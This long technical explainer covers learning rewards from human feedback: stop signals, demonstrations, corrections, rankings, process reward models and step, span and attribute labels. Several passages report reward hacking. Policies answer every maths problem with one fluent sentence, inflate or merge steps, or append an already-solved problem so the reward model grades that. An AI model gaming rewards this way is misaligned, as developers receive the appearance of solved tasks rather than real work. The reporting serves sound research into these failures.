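| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to follow the push |
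| Off switch | Press the button or leave it alone | Press: the robot stays where it is. Leave: the robot carries on as planned |

For a comparison, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model with β multiplying the gap. For the off switch, suppose that carrying on is worth −2, staying put is worth 0, and β is 1. The probability that the person presses the button is:

P(stop) = exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(−2)) = 1 / 1.135 = 0.881

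Pressing the button therefore adds only 0.127 to the loss. Not pressing it has a probability of 0.119 and adds 2.127, because letting the robot continue is strong evidence that the current reward for its plan is too low.

Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by imagining a person who settles for "good enough" and whose choices fall short of the best option by some average amount. Of all the probability distributions with that average shortfall, the exponential one has the highest entropy, so using it requires the fewest assumptions about how the person chooses. A larger shortfall corresponds to a lower β. In the off-switch example, a person with β = 1 loses 2 with a probability of 0.119, so their average shortfall is about 0.24.

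The framework also covers behaviour that nobody intended as feedback. If a room has a paved path and a spotless carpet, a robot can infer that earlier occupants avoided the carpet and that it should too. Praise and punishment also fit the framework. Trainers tend to judge an agent against their expectations, so the grounding maps praise to what the robot did and punishment to what the trainer had expected it to do.

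### Scoring a demonstration action by action

Learning a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning, because it starts with behaviour and works back to the reward that would explain it. In principle, the denominator of the formula includes every trajectory the person could have shown. A robot with four possible moves and 20 steps has about a trillion of them. A common shortcut treats a demonstration as a series of separate choices and scores each action by Q*, the action value from the regret model:

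P(τ | r) = ∏ₜ exp(β Q*(sₜ, aₜ)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(sₜ, b))

Suppose a demonstrator starts five steps from the goal in the grid where each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. At the first step, moving towards the goal has a value of −5, standing still −6 and moving away −7. With β = 1, the probabilities of these actions are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The differences between the values are the same at every step, so the probability of walking straight to the goal is 0.665⁵ = 0.130, and the loss is 2.04. Training raises the value of each demonstrated action relative to the alternatives in the same state.

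As with regret, recomputing Q* after every update would be slow. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, train a second network to estimate the action values and add a penalty that keeps the two networks consistent:

r(s, a) ≈ Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action taken there. In the grid with γ = 1, the first step towards the goal gives −5 − (−4) = −1, the correct reward for a step. This relation is exact for optimal values only when a′ was the best available action, so it is less accurate on trajectories with suboptimal actions.

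The loss compares actions only in states that the demonstrator visited. If an expert driver never leaves the road, for example, the demonstrations don't show how to get out of a ditch or whether the ditch is worse than the verge. When Baur and colleagues learned a reward from two demonstrations on a 10-by-10 grid, the model's uncertainty was low along the expert's path and high across large parts of the rest of the grid.

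The method can also treat a clumsy movement as an intended one. Someone who guides a robot arm by hand may take a detour because the arm is heavy. A low β allows for occasional mistakes of this kind, but if the demonstrator makes the same mistake every time, no value of β will separate it from a real preference.

### Demonstrations as the winners of comparisons

Another approach avoids action values by treating each demonstration as the winner of a comparison. Metz and colleagues got better results when the loser was random behaviour than when it was other sub-optimal behaviour. This may be because the demonstration is almost certainly better than random behaviour, so the label is right, whereas a partly trained agent may do nearly as well as the demonstrator on a short clip.

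However, the reward model soon stops learning much from such easy pairs. Once it scores the demonstration 5 points above the alternative, the gradient is only 0.007 in size. It could reach that gap by recognising smooth, purposeful movement, without learning what distinguishes a good performance from an excellent one. These pairs also always rank the demonstration higher, so the reward model can't learn from them how to improve on it.

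Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) solved this problem by ranking the demonstrations against one another. Their method, T-REX, introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, learns a reward that gives higher-ranked demonstrations higher total scores. It samples short clips from two demonstrations and applies the same loss that Christiano and colleagues used, with the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as the winner. Some labels are wrong because a good demonstration can contain a bad stretch, but a handful of demonstrations can supply thousands of pairs.

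Suppose three demonstrations show a robot running at speeds of 1, 2 and 3, with faster runs ranked higher. A reward proportional to speed fits this ranking and gives a speed of 6 an even higher score. A reinforcement learning algorithm can then look for a way to run that fast. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would instead look for a reward that makes the demonstrated speeds seem nearly optimal.

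The ranking doesn't guarantee that the learned reward keeps rising past 3, because a reward that peaks at 3 and then falls fits the same data. Which one the network learns depends on its design and on what else varies between the demonstrations.

In T-REX's experiments with three simulated robots, the demonstrations came from early stages of an agent's training, and a program ranked them by their true returns. The researchers kept only the worst 9 to 40 trajectories, depending on the test. They trained five reward networks on 5,000 pairs of 50-step clips and rewarded the agent with the average of the networks' scores, plus the environment's standard penalty for using too much force. Across these tasks and a set of Atari games, the trained agents often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration. T-REX also worked when the rankings were considerably noisy. It could even rank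 a novice's attempts by the order in which they occurred, since novices tend to improve with practice.

A follow-up method, D-REX, removed the need for anyone to rank the demonstrations. As *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* describes it, D-REX first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator and then mixes in random actions. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) gives the mixture as:

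π_η(a | s) = η U(a) + (1 − η) π_copy(a | s)

U picks every action with equal probability, and η is the share of noise. If the copy chooses the right one of four actions 90% of the time, the mixture chooses it 77% of the time at η = 0.2 and 51% of the time at η = 0.6. D-REX assumes that more noise means worse behaviour, so it ranks trajectories with less noise higher and trains on the ranking as T-REX does.

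*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) introduced D-REX and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. The paper reports the best of three training runs, as judged by the true reward, so its results overstate what a developer without access to that reward could expect. In the game Q\*bert, the agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. This beats any demonstrator's score, but it is probably not what the demonstrator was trying to do. A comparison with a reward of +1 for every step showed that D-REX had learned to do more than stay alive, except in Pong.

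Later work questioned the assumption about noise. A little noise may hardly affect a robot, slightly more may make it fall, and any beyond that changes little. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* therefore estimated from data how noise affects performance, and outperformed D-REX by an average of 87.5% on three robotics tasks. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a rival method, adds that performance may not fall steadily with noise in complex tasks and that T-REX needs people to supply rankings. It also objects that both D-REX and T-REX fix the reward before training the policy. An agent that surpasses its demonstrators will reach states they never visited, on which the reward model was not trained. Collecting new comparisons as the policy improves, as in the 2017 experiments, reduces this problem but requires more human work.

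### What a correction is better than

A correction starts from something the agent did, so it points to a particular fault. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of water too low over a laptop, and a person lifts it by 10 cm halfway along its path. The lift affects one moment, but the reward function scores a whole trajectory. Jeon and colleagues' grounding keeps both ends of the path fixed and spreads the change smoothly between them. In a simple version with five points, the lifts are 0, 5, 10, 5 and 0 cm.

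The option set determines how much the robot learns from this push. If it contains every push the person could have given, the choice of 10 cm is evidence against 5 cm and 15 cm as well as against leaving the path alone. The simpler and more common approach is to pair the corrected path with the original one. Take two candidate reward functions, with invented values and β = 1:

| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
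|---|---|---|
| Lift of 0 cm | −2 | −2 |
| Lift of 5 cm | −0.5 | −1 |
| Lift of 10 cm | 0 | 0 |
| Lift of 15 cm | −0.5 | 1 |
| Probability of choosing 10 cm from all four | 0.426 | 0.237 |
| Probability of preferring 10 cm to the original | 0.881 | 0.881 |

Comparing only the old and new paths can't distinguish between the two rewards, although the second would teach the robot to lift the cup too high. Comparing the new path with the full set of options favours the first reward, but only if the person chose the height with some care. If they just shoved the arm out of danger, the correction shows little more than that the new path is better than the old one, so the pairwise interpretation is safer.

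Written answers have too many possible edits to list, so the practical choice is to treat a correction as a preference pair, with the edited version preferred to the original. The two versions share most of their text, which makes the reason for the preference easier to identify than with two unrelated answers. But if editors mostly add missing material, the edited version is usually longer, which can bias the reward model toward longer answers.

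The pairwise loss assumes that the correction was an improvement. In Metz and colleagues' experiments, an expert policy generated the corrections, and the researchers kept only those with a higher return than the original. Corrections from real people sometimes make things worse, for example by moving a cup away from a laptop but into a lamp.

### When a person stops the agent

The off-switch formula depends on what the robot would have done next. After a stop, that part of the trajectory never happens, so the developer has to predict it, and the person who pressed the switch may have expected something different. The formula also treats the press as a single decision and doesn't explain why the person pressed the switch on, say, the fifth step rather than the second.

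Baur and colleagues model the timing with a hazard, which is the probability of a stop at a given step if none has happened yet. In their model, supervisors lose patience as mistakes accumulate. The size of a mistake, Δ, is the regret of that step, measured as in Knox and colleagues' preference model. The hazard at step τ is:

h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ Σₜ ρ^(τ−t) Δ(sₜ, aₜ)), summed from t = 1 to τ

Here τ is a time step, not a trajectory. A higher λ describes a stricter supervisor. The memory factor ρ lies between 0 and 1, and lower values make old mistakes fade faster. The probability of a first stop at step τ is the probability of getting that far without one, multiplied by the hazard:

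P(stop at τ) = h(τ) × ∏ₜ (1 − h(t)), with the product over the steps before τ

In the grid, with λ and ρ both set to 0.5, a robot that takes one good step, two bad ones and another good one gives:

| Step | Δ | Accumulated mistakes | Hazard | Probability of the first stop here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, towards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, away | 2 | 2 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| 3, away | 2 | 3 | 0.777 | 0.286 |
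| 4, towards | 0 | 1.5 | 0.528 | 0.043 |

The remaining 0.039 is the probability that the person lets all four steps pass. If a clip ends without a stop, this probability goes into the loss. Statisticians call such an observation censored, since the person might have stopped the robot later.

The researchers did not measure λ and ρ for real supervisors. A program generated the stops from the same formula, with ρ = 0.1, so a mistake lost 90% of its weight at each step. The researchers set λ so that the worst accumulation of mistakes in a typical clip would produce a hazard of 0.632.

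The off-switch and hazard models can assign very different probabilities to the same stop. Suppose a robot rolls slowly towards a staircase and could still turn away. The off-switch model makes a press almost certain because a fall lies ahead. The hazard model gives a stop a low probability because each step is only a small mistake as long as turning back is easy. The off-switch model better describes a supervisor who expects the robot to keep going, while the hazard model better describes one who loses patience with a robot that wanders around harmlessly.

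Some robotics researchers skip the feedback model and convert an intervention directly into a reward. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that gives the robot a negative reward at the moment a person takes over. This doesn't depend on the person's own actions being nearly optimal, only on the takeover being a bad sign. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over the steps leading up to the intervention:

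new reward at step t − i = old reward − λ_int ρⁱ, for i = 0, 1, …, I − 1

Here t is the last step before the person takes over, and I is the number of steps that receive a penalty. If λ_int = 0.4, ρ = 0.5 and I = 3, the penalties are 0.4 for the last step, 0.2 for the one before it and 0.1 for the one before that. Earlier steps get smaller penalties because their contribution to the problem is less certain. The developers scale the penalty to the task reward and limit its total in episodes with many interventions, because avoiding interventions could otherwise become more important than completing the task.

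Supervisors are also inconsistent and may step in in a situation they allowed the day before. *GAINS* (2026) handles this by learning a distribution of possible returns for each action instead of one average, then choosing actions by their returns in the bad cases. In simulation and on two real robotic systems, it trained more efficiently than existing methods that learn from interventions.

A stop marks behaviour as bad without showing an alternative. In Baur and colleagues' grids, stops identified dangerous areas clearly but gave little guidance about where to go instead. Under the off-switch model, any number of presses is consistent with a reward that makes standing still the best behaviour. Only the occasions when the person left the robot alone are evidence against that reward. The hazard model is better in this respect because standing still in the grid is also penalised, with a Δ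 of 1 per step, so it predicts that a supervisor will eventually stop an idle robot too.

### When the option set is wrong

In a comparison, the person sees both options on the screen. With demonstrations, corrections and stop signals, the developer has to guess what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper and larger one nearby. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that people like to pay more for fewer peanuts. The correct option set contains only the expensive packet, so the formula gives the purchase a probability of 1 under every reward function, and the robot should learn nothing from it. Likewise, it should learn nothing from an unpressed off switch if the supervisor was out of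 the room.

If the robot is wrong about which options the person was choosing from, it can learn the reverse of what the person values. Suppose four routes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0. The person knows only the last two and demonstrates the better one, worth 1. The robot wrongly assumes that the person chose from the first three, where this route is the worst. With β = 1, the true reward gives the demonstration a probability of 0.090, while a reward with all the signs reversed gives it 0.665. If the robot initially treated the two rewards as equally likely, it now treats the reversed reward as 7.4 times as likely as the true one.

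Freedman and colleagues tested several kinds of error in four simulated grids containing lava and a goal. The median loss in performance was zero for every kind, because a mistaken belief about the reward often still led to the right policy. The largest losses came from cases like the four routes, where the two sets overlapped only partly and the person's set lacked the best option. These losses could be ten times as large as those from errors with only one of these two features.

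In a fifth grid, the best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as many people would if asked to demonstrate a task with a "goal", and so took a long path through lava. The robot interpreted this choice as a rejection of the safer route and learned a reward that led to poor behaviour.

Some errors cancel out on average. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected harm is zero if the person would give the same feedback from either of two sets of options and the robot is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first. The result doesn't cover a robot that consistently errs in one direction, such as one that always overestimates how many routes people know.

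### How much each format rules out

If people never made mistakes, each piece of feedback would eliminate every reward function that disagreed with it. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, used this idea to compare the formats. In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the reward chooses feedback that will let a learner recover it. Their rewards are weighted sums of known features, with weights w. If Φ(τ) is the discounted total of each feature along a trajectory, a preference for τ⁺ over τ⁻ gives the constraint:

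w · (Φ(τ⁺) − Φ(τ⁻)) ≥ 0

The fewer weights that satisfy all the constraints, the less uncertainty remains about the reward. For example, suppose a robot can take three routes from the same starting point, and the unknown reward subtracts a cost for each step and each patch of mud:

| Route | Steps | Patches of mud |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |

Route 1 is both the shortest and the cleanest, so it is the best route for any positive penalties on steps and mud, and a demonstration of it can't show how the two penalties compare. A comparison that favours route 2 over route 3 can. Route 2 has one more step and two fewer patches of mud, so the penalty for a patch must be at least half the penalty for a step.

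Larian and colleagues proved that an unlimited supply of comparisons leaves a smaller set of possible rewards than an unlimited supply of demonstrations, corrections or stops. The proof works because each constraint from the other formats is itself a comparison between two trajectories. A demonstration is preferred to the alternatives from the same starting point, a correction to the original trajectory, and a halted trajectory to its continuation. A teacher who can compare any two trajectories can supply all of these constraints, plus others such as the order of two poor routes or of routes from different starting points. They also assume that at least one of these extra comparisons rules out additional rewards.

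This result concerns what comparisons could express under conditions far from ordinary practice. The teacher must be able to compare any two trajectories without error, including ones that no agent would normally produce. The paper leaves noisy human feedback to future work. In one small grid, with only five pieces of feedback of each type, demonstrations narrowed the set of possible rewards the most, because each demonstration ranks one trajectory above many alternatives. Each comparison, correction or stop added only one constraint.

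More feedback can't always make up for a limited environment. If a grid contains no mud, no number of comparisons there can reveal the penalty for crossing it, so a robot that later meets mud has to guess. Larian and colleagues proved a general version of this point and developed an algorithm that first chooses informative environments, then chooses feedback within them. In simulated grids, rewards learned this way led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour in environments the learner hadn't seen.

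The choice of examples could also matter more than the theoretical advantage of comparisons. When the researchers picked feedback at random in a set of grids with lava, stops led to better behaviour than comparisons. Most stops came just before the robot entered lava, the worst mistake in those grids, whereas two randomly chosen trajectories seldom differed in how much lava they touched.

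## Feedback on steps, features and attributes

A comparison, a rating or a stop usually covers a whole clip or answer, so the reward model has to infer which part of it mattered. People can supply that information directly by marking one step of a solution, one phrase in an answer or one object on a screen. Each of these formats adds an assumption about how behaviour divides into parts:

| Format | What the person marks | Training target | Extra assumption |
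|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels | Each step of a solution as right or wrong | The probability that the step is right | People can judge steps one at a time |
| Text spans | Faulty phrases and the type of each fault | For each type, whether a passage contains that fault | Unmarked text has no faults |
| Attributes | Which of two clips shows more of a quality, such as speed | A strength score for each quality | The list covers every quality that matters |
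| Visual highlights | The objects that matter in an image | A map of the relevant areas | Everything relevant is visible |
| Keypoints | The decisive moments in a clip | The nearest decisive state | Good behaviour passes through similar states |
| Descriptions | One value for a group of similar states and actions | That value, for a typical member of the group | Similar states and actions deserve similar rewards |

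### A label on the answer or on each step

An outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer to a problem is correct. A process reward model predicts whether each step towards it is correct. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the two predictions in this way:

Outcome: p = P(final answer correct | question, whole solution)

Process: pₜ = P(step t correct | question, steps 1 to t)

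For example, suppose three tickets cost £12 each, with 25% off and a single £2 booking fee. A language model solves the problem in four steps, and a process reward model gives each step a probability of being right:

| Step | Person's label | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The discount is 25% of 12, which is 3 | Right | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| 2. Each ticket costs 12 − 3 = 9 | Right | 0.90 | 0.105 |
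| 3. Three tickets cost 3 × 9 = 28 | Wrong | 0.40 | 0.511 |
| 4. With the fee, the total is 28 + 2 = 30 | None | 0.80 | None |

The loss is the usual cross-entropy, which is −log p for a right step and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one. Most of the loss comes from step 3, which is wrong, so training mainly lowers that step's score.

An outcome label shows only that the answer of 30 is wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained outcome models to predict this label after every token (a word or piece of a word). The target for the ticket solution would therefore be "wrong" even during its first two steps, which are correct. As with labels on whole clips, the model can learn that these steps are harmless only from other examples.

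Step 4 has no label because Lightman and colleagues stopped labeling at the first mistake. This kept the comparison with outcome labels simple, because step labels then add only the mistake's location. Annotators also don't have to decide whether a step that adds correctly to a wrong number counts as right.

Their annotators could also label a step neutral, for example if it was valid but a poor suggestion. The process reward model learned to predict which of the three labels a step would get. The researchers could decide afterwards whether to count neutral steps as right or wrong.

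### Combining the step scores

To choose between two solutions, a developer has to turn each one's step scores into a single number. The usual options are the product, the minimum and the last score. Suppose a second solution to the ticket problem is correct but gets less confident scores:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.274 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
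| Correct | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.75 | 0.384 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The product and the minimum rank the correct solution higher, while the last score ranks the wrong one higher. The product estimates the probability that every step is right, but it penalises length. A solution with eight steps, each scored 0.85, has a product of 0.272, slightly below that of the wrong solution, although none of its steps looks doubtful. The minimum avoids this penalty but gives the same score to a solution with one weak step and a solution with five equally weak ones.

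The last score is suitable when the model instead predicts the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Such a model might score the steps of a good solution to a hard problem 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95, because success becomes more likely as the work proceeds. The product of these scores is only 0.228, since it counts the early uncertainty again at every step. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) therefore used the last score for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which estimates the chance of success, and the minimum for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which locates the first error.

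For models trained on correctness labels, the choice between the product and the minimum of the step scores may matter little. With neutral steps counted as correct, Lightman and colleagues' model solved 78.2% of test problems using the product and 77.6% using the minimum.

### The 2023 experiment with human step labels

Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 usable step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition problems. To become annotators, applicants had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of a set of screening questions. Most of the solutions annotators saw had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, so the model had missed at least one mistake.

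The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 into a process reward model and tested it on 500 held-out problems. A separate version of GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the solution that the reward model scored highest had the correct answer for 78.2% of the problems. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and it fell further behind the process model as the number of solutions grew. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process model chose a correct answer for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

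These two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the format of the labels may not explain the whole gap. A second experiment used smaller models and trained both kinds of reward model on the same solutions. Human labeling would have cost too much, so the researchers used the large process model to label the solutions instead. The reward models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data tested.

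Some of the advantage came from solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which a check of the final answer labels as correct. When the large process model supplied the outcome labels instead, marking a solution correct only if it classified every step as correct, the outcome models improved noticeably. They still fell short of the models trained on step labels, so the location of the mistake was useful in itself.

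Earlier work on grade-school problems found similar error rates with step and outcome labels. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from what they found to scale, because in their data a few step labels performed about as well as many outcome labels. They did not train a policy on any of these rewards, so their results concern only the selection of finished solutions.

### Estimating step labels automatically

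A program can estimate how good a step is by letting a language model continue from it several times. A method called Math-Shepherd does this with problems whose answers are known. In the version that *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) uses, a model writes 15 solutions to each problem and then eight continuations from each intermediate step. Suppose the continuations of the ticket solution turn out as follows:

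| Continue after | Continuations with the right answer | Estimated target |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
| Step 2 | 8 of 8 | 1.000 |
| Step 3 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 |

The reward model can learn these shares directly, or the developer can use a cut-off to convert them to right-or-wrong labels. No person has to read the solution, but the method takes 360 continuations per problem when solutions have four steps. The estimates are also rough. If the true chance of success is 50%, the share from eight continuations is typically off by about 18 percentage points.

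The target is the chance that this particular language model will finish correctly, not whether the step itself is correct. A correct first step in a very hard problem may score zero because the model can't do the rest, while a wrong step may score well if the model often notices and repairs the mistake. For agents that browse the web or use software, the chance of success may be a more natural target than correctness. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that there is no clear-cut test of whether a single action by such an agent is correct, so developers must estimate its value from the eventual outcome.

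In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) removed the need for known answers by having a language model check every step of a solution 16 times and taking the majority verdict on each. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled themselves, the majority verdict matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. A reward model trained on the majority verdicts scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single checks.

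Showing the checking model the correct answer produced a slightly worse reward model, at 66.4. Rahman and colleagues explain that the checking model then judged steps by the outcome, approving flawed steps in solutions with the right answer and rejecting sound steps in solutions with the wrong one. A majority vote avoids this problem and removes random mistakes, but it keeps any mistake that the checking model makes nearly every time.

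### Training policies on step rewards

Step rewards should make reinforcement learning easier, because the policy receives a signal throughout its solution instead of only at the end. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each step a reward equal to the logarithm of its predicted probability of being correct. In the ticket solution, these rewards are −0.051, −0.105, −0.916 and −0.223, so step 3, which contains the mistake, gets the lowest reward. The rewards add up to the logarithm of 0.274, the product of the four probabilities.

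This formula also encourages the policy to write less. No reward can exceed zero, so every step lowers the total unless the reward model gives it a probability of 1 of being correct. Four steps at 0.95 total −0.21, while one step at 0.95 gets −0.05. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a related failure in a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on step rewards alone, which eventually wrote a single reasoning step and stopped. When the researchers trained the reward model differently, the trivial answers disappeared, but the policy put its whole solution into one long step.

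Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics exam, using only the scores of a process reward model. With the Skywork reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to reply to every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so the minimum step score is high.

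The Skywork policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out what the reward model was responding to, the researchers reworded these solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward on new problems fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The original policy averaged 0.246, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that process reward models detect fluent writing rather than check reasoning. This describes the Skywork model better than the Qwen model, whose scores fell by an average of 0.85 when the researchers changed the numbers in a question but left the solution unchanged. The training experiment was also a severe test, because a policy with 1.5 billion parameters rarely solves an AIME problem and so produced few correct solutions for the reward model to reward.

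Rahman and colleagues got better results with a 7-billion-parameter policy. Their reward model writes an explanation and a verdict for each step, followed by an overall yes or no. They compared four ways of using this output:

| Reward | How it uses the steps | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | Not at all | 41.1% |
| Verdict plus share of correct steps | Adds 0.4 × the share of correct steps to 0.6 × the verdict | Lowest of the four |
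| Verdict blended with step rewards | Gives 80% of the weight to the verdict and 20% to the steps | 41.2% |
| Selective | Applies the verdict only to steps whose own label agrees with it | 44.0% |

The averages cover three mathematics tests. The paper's main results table implies an average of 45.1% for the overall verdict on the same tests, so the order of the four methods is more reliable than the exact figures.

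Step labels seem best suited to picking out which steps to reinforce or penalize, and the selective reward uses them this way. In the ticket solution, the overall verdict is "no", so training makes step 3 less likely and leaves steps 1 and 2 alone. In a successful solution, training reinforces only the steps labelled correct.

In the paper's main result, the reward model beat a program that checks final answers, by 47.4% to 43.9% over six tests. This result comes from the overall verdict, so it doesn't show that rewarding individual steps helps. On two of the tests, the lead was one problem out of 30.

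The policies also exploited the way each formula counts steps. Under the formula that uses the share of correct steps, a failed solution with three correct steps out of four earns 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. Splitting the correct work into 19 small steps raises the share to 19 out of 20 and the reward to 0.38, although the mistake remains. Policies learned to do this, and Rahman and colleagues call it step inflation.

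The blended reward had the opposite effect, because it divides each step's reward by the number of steps. Before normalisation, each step in a solution with four correct steps earns 0.25, whereas a solution written as one correct step earns 1. Policies therefore merged all their work into one step. Some also appended an unrelated problem they had already solved, and the reward model graded that one instead. The researchers needed strict format checks and penalties on step counts to prevent these exploits.

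Such results have made researchers wary of using step scores as the main reward. *VeriGate* (2026) calls this problematic because policies can exploit consistent errors in the reward model. One alternative is to give step rewards only when the final result passes an independent test. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes Posterior-GRPO, a method for writing code that makes the reward for reasoning depend on the result of running the program. An empty or unrelated answer then gets no reward, however good its steps look. But a solution with one small slip at the end also gets no reward for its sound steps, which brings back part of the problem step labels were meant to solve.

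### Marked passages in text

Ordinary prose has no obvious steps, but a person can highlight a faulty phrase and choose the type of fault from a list, such as "factually wrong" or "irrelevant". The developer divides each answer into passages, usually sentences, and trains a separate reward model for each type of fault. Each model learns to predict whether a passage contains a highlight of its type. A true but irrelevant sentence is therefore a good example for the factual-error model and a bad example for the irrelevance model.

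The reward for a passage combines the predictions, with a weight w for each type k:

reward(passage) = − Σₖ wₖ × P(fault of type k in the passage)

Suppose factual errors have a weight of 1 and irrelevance a weight of 0.5, and the models make these predictions for an answer of three sentences:

| Sentence | Factual error | Irrelevant | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.75 |
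| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.40 |

The reinforcement learning algorithm receives each reward at the end of the sentence it applies to, so it can discourage sentence 2 more strongly than sentence 1. The developer can also change a weight without collecting new labels. Neither would be possible with only a single preference between two answers.

The three rewards add up to −1.30, but an empty answer would earn 0. Annotators can't highlight missing information, so this scheme needs another reward model that scores the whole answer for completeness. The scheme also treats unmarked text as free of faults. If annotators overlook subtle factual errors more often than obvious ones, the factual model will learn to score the subtle ones as correct.

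### Attributes of movement

Two people can prefer different clips of a walking robot because one cares about speed and the other about a natural gait. Yuan and colleagues separate these judgements in Uni-RLHF by asking annotators to compare two clips on one attribute at a time. For a simulated walker, the attributes were speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and how human the movement looks. A network gives each clip a strength score for every attribute, and it is trained on the comparisons with a Bradley-Terry loss applied to each attribute separately.

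The scores don't yet form a reward, because more of an attribute isn't always better. For leg preference, a high score means the robot favours its left leg and a low score means it favours its right, so normal walking is in the middle. The developer therefore rescales each attribute's scores to run from 0 to 1 and chooses a target value for each attribute. The clip closer to the targets wins each new comparison, and these comparisons train the reward model.

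For example, suppose clip 1 scores 0.9 for speed and 0.4 for human-like movement, and clip 2 scores 0.6 and 0.8:

| Target (speed, human-like) | Distance of clip 1 | Distance of clip 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.4) | 0.10 | 0.57 | Clip 1 |
| (0.6, 0.9) | 0.58 | 0.10 | Clip 2 |

The same human labels yield opposite preferences. The reward model takes the target as an extra input, so one network can serve many targets.

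This step assumes that a difference of 0.1 matters equally for every attribute. A target of 0.6 for human-like movement has no fixed meaning, because the scale depends on the least and most human-like clips in the data. The attributes can also overlap. Yuan and colleagues told annotators to mark the stride as weaker if the robot was falling or shaking, so the stride score partly measures stability.

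In a small check, five people watched three clips of a policy with human-like movement set to 0.1, 0.6 and 1. All five correctly identified the most human-like clip, and four identified the least human-like one. This shows that the policy could follow the setting at the extremes, but not how precisely it could do so.

### Highlights and keypoints

In two other formats that Yuan and colleagues encode, the labels change the policy's input instead of becoming a reward, so the reward has to come from another source.

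For visual feedback, a person marks the objects that matter in an image. On an Atari game, a detector first draws boxes around everything it recognises, such as a key, monsters and ladders, and the person removes the irrelevant ones. A network then learns to predict a map that scores each pixel's relevance from 0 to 1. The policy can receive this map alongside the image, or the developer can multiply the image by the map. Multiplication darkens or removes everything outside the marked areas, including any relevant object that was missed. With the map as a separate input, the policy still receives the whole image.

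For keypoint feedback, a person marks the moments in a clip that decide whether the agent succeeds, such as picking up a key and opening a door. A network g learns to predict the marked state nearest to the current one:

loss = Σₜ ‖g(sₜ) − s_key‖

The policy receives this prediction as a subgoal. In two simulated mazes, adding keypoints raised one algorithm's average score from 59.5 to 131.7 in one maze and from 97.1 to 150.6 in the other. Each average comes from only three runs, and the scores varied widely. The rule can also fail, because the nearest keypoint may be one the agent has already passed. For example, an agent that has just picked up the key could receive the key's location as its next subgoal.

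### One value for many similar states

Descriptive feedback is a statement such as "states and actions like these are worth 3". Metz and colleagues clustered recorded states and actions into 10,000 groups by similarity. The average member of each group became an input to the reward model, and the group's average reward became the target for a squared-error loss. In a variant called descriptive preferences, the label indicates only which of two groups is better, and the model learns from it with the comparison loss.

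Most other formats in this experiment give one label to a segment of up to 50 steps, but a description applies to a single state and action. The reward model therefore doesn't have to divide a total among many steps. One judgement also covers every member of the group.

The method depends on what the algorithm counts as similar. Suppose a group contains ten moves near a cliff edge. Nine are safe and have a reward of 1 each, while one goes over the edge and has a reward of −20. The group's average reward is −1.1, which is wrong for all ten moves. Smaller groups would separate the fall from the safe moves but require more judgements.

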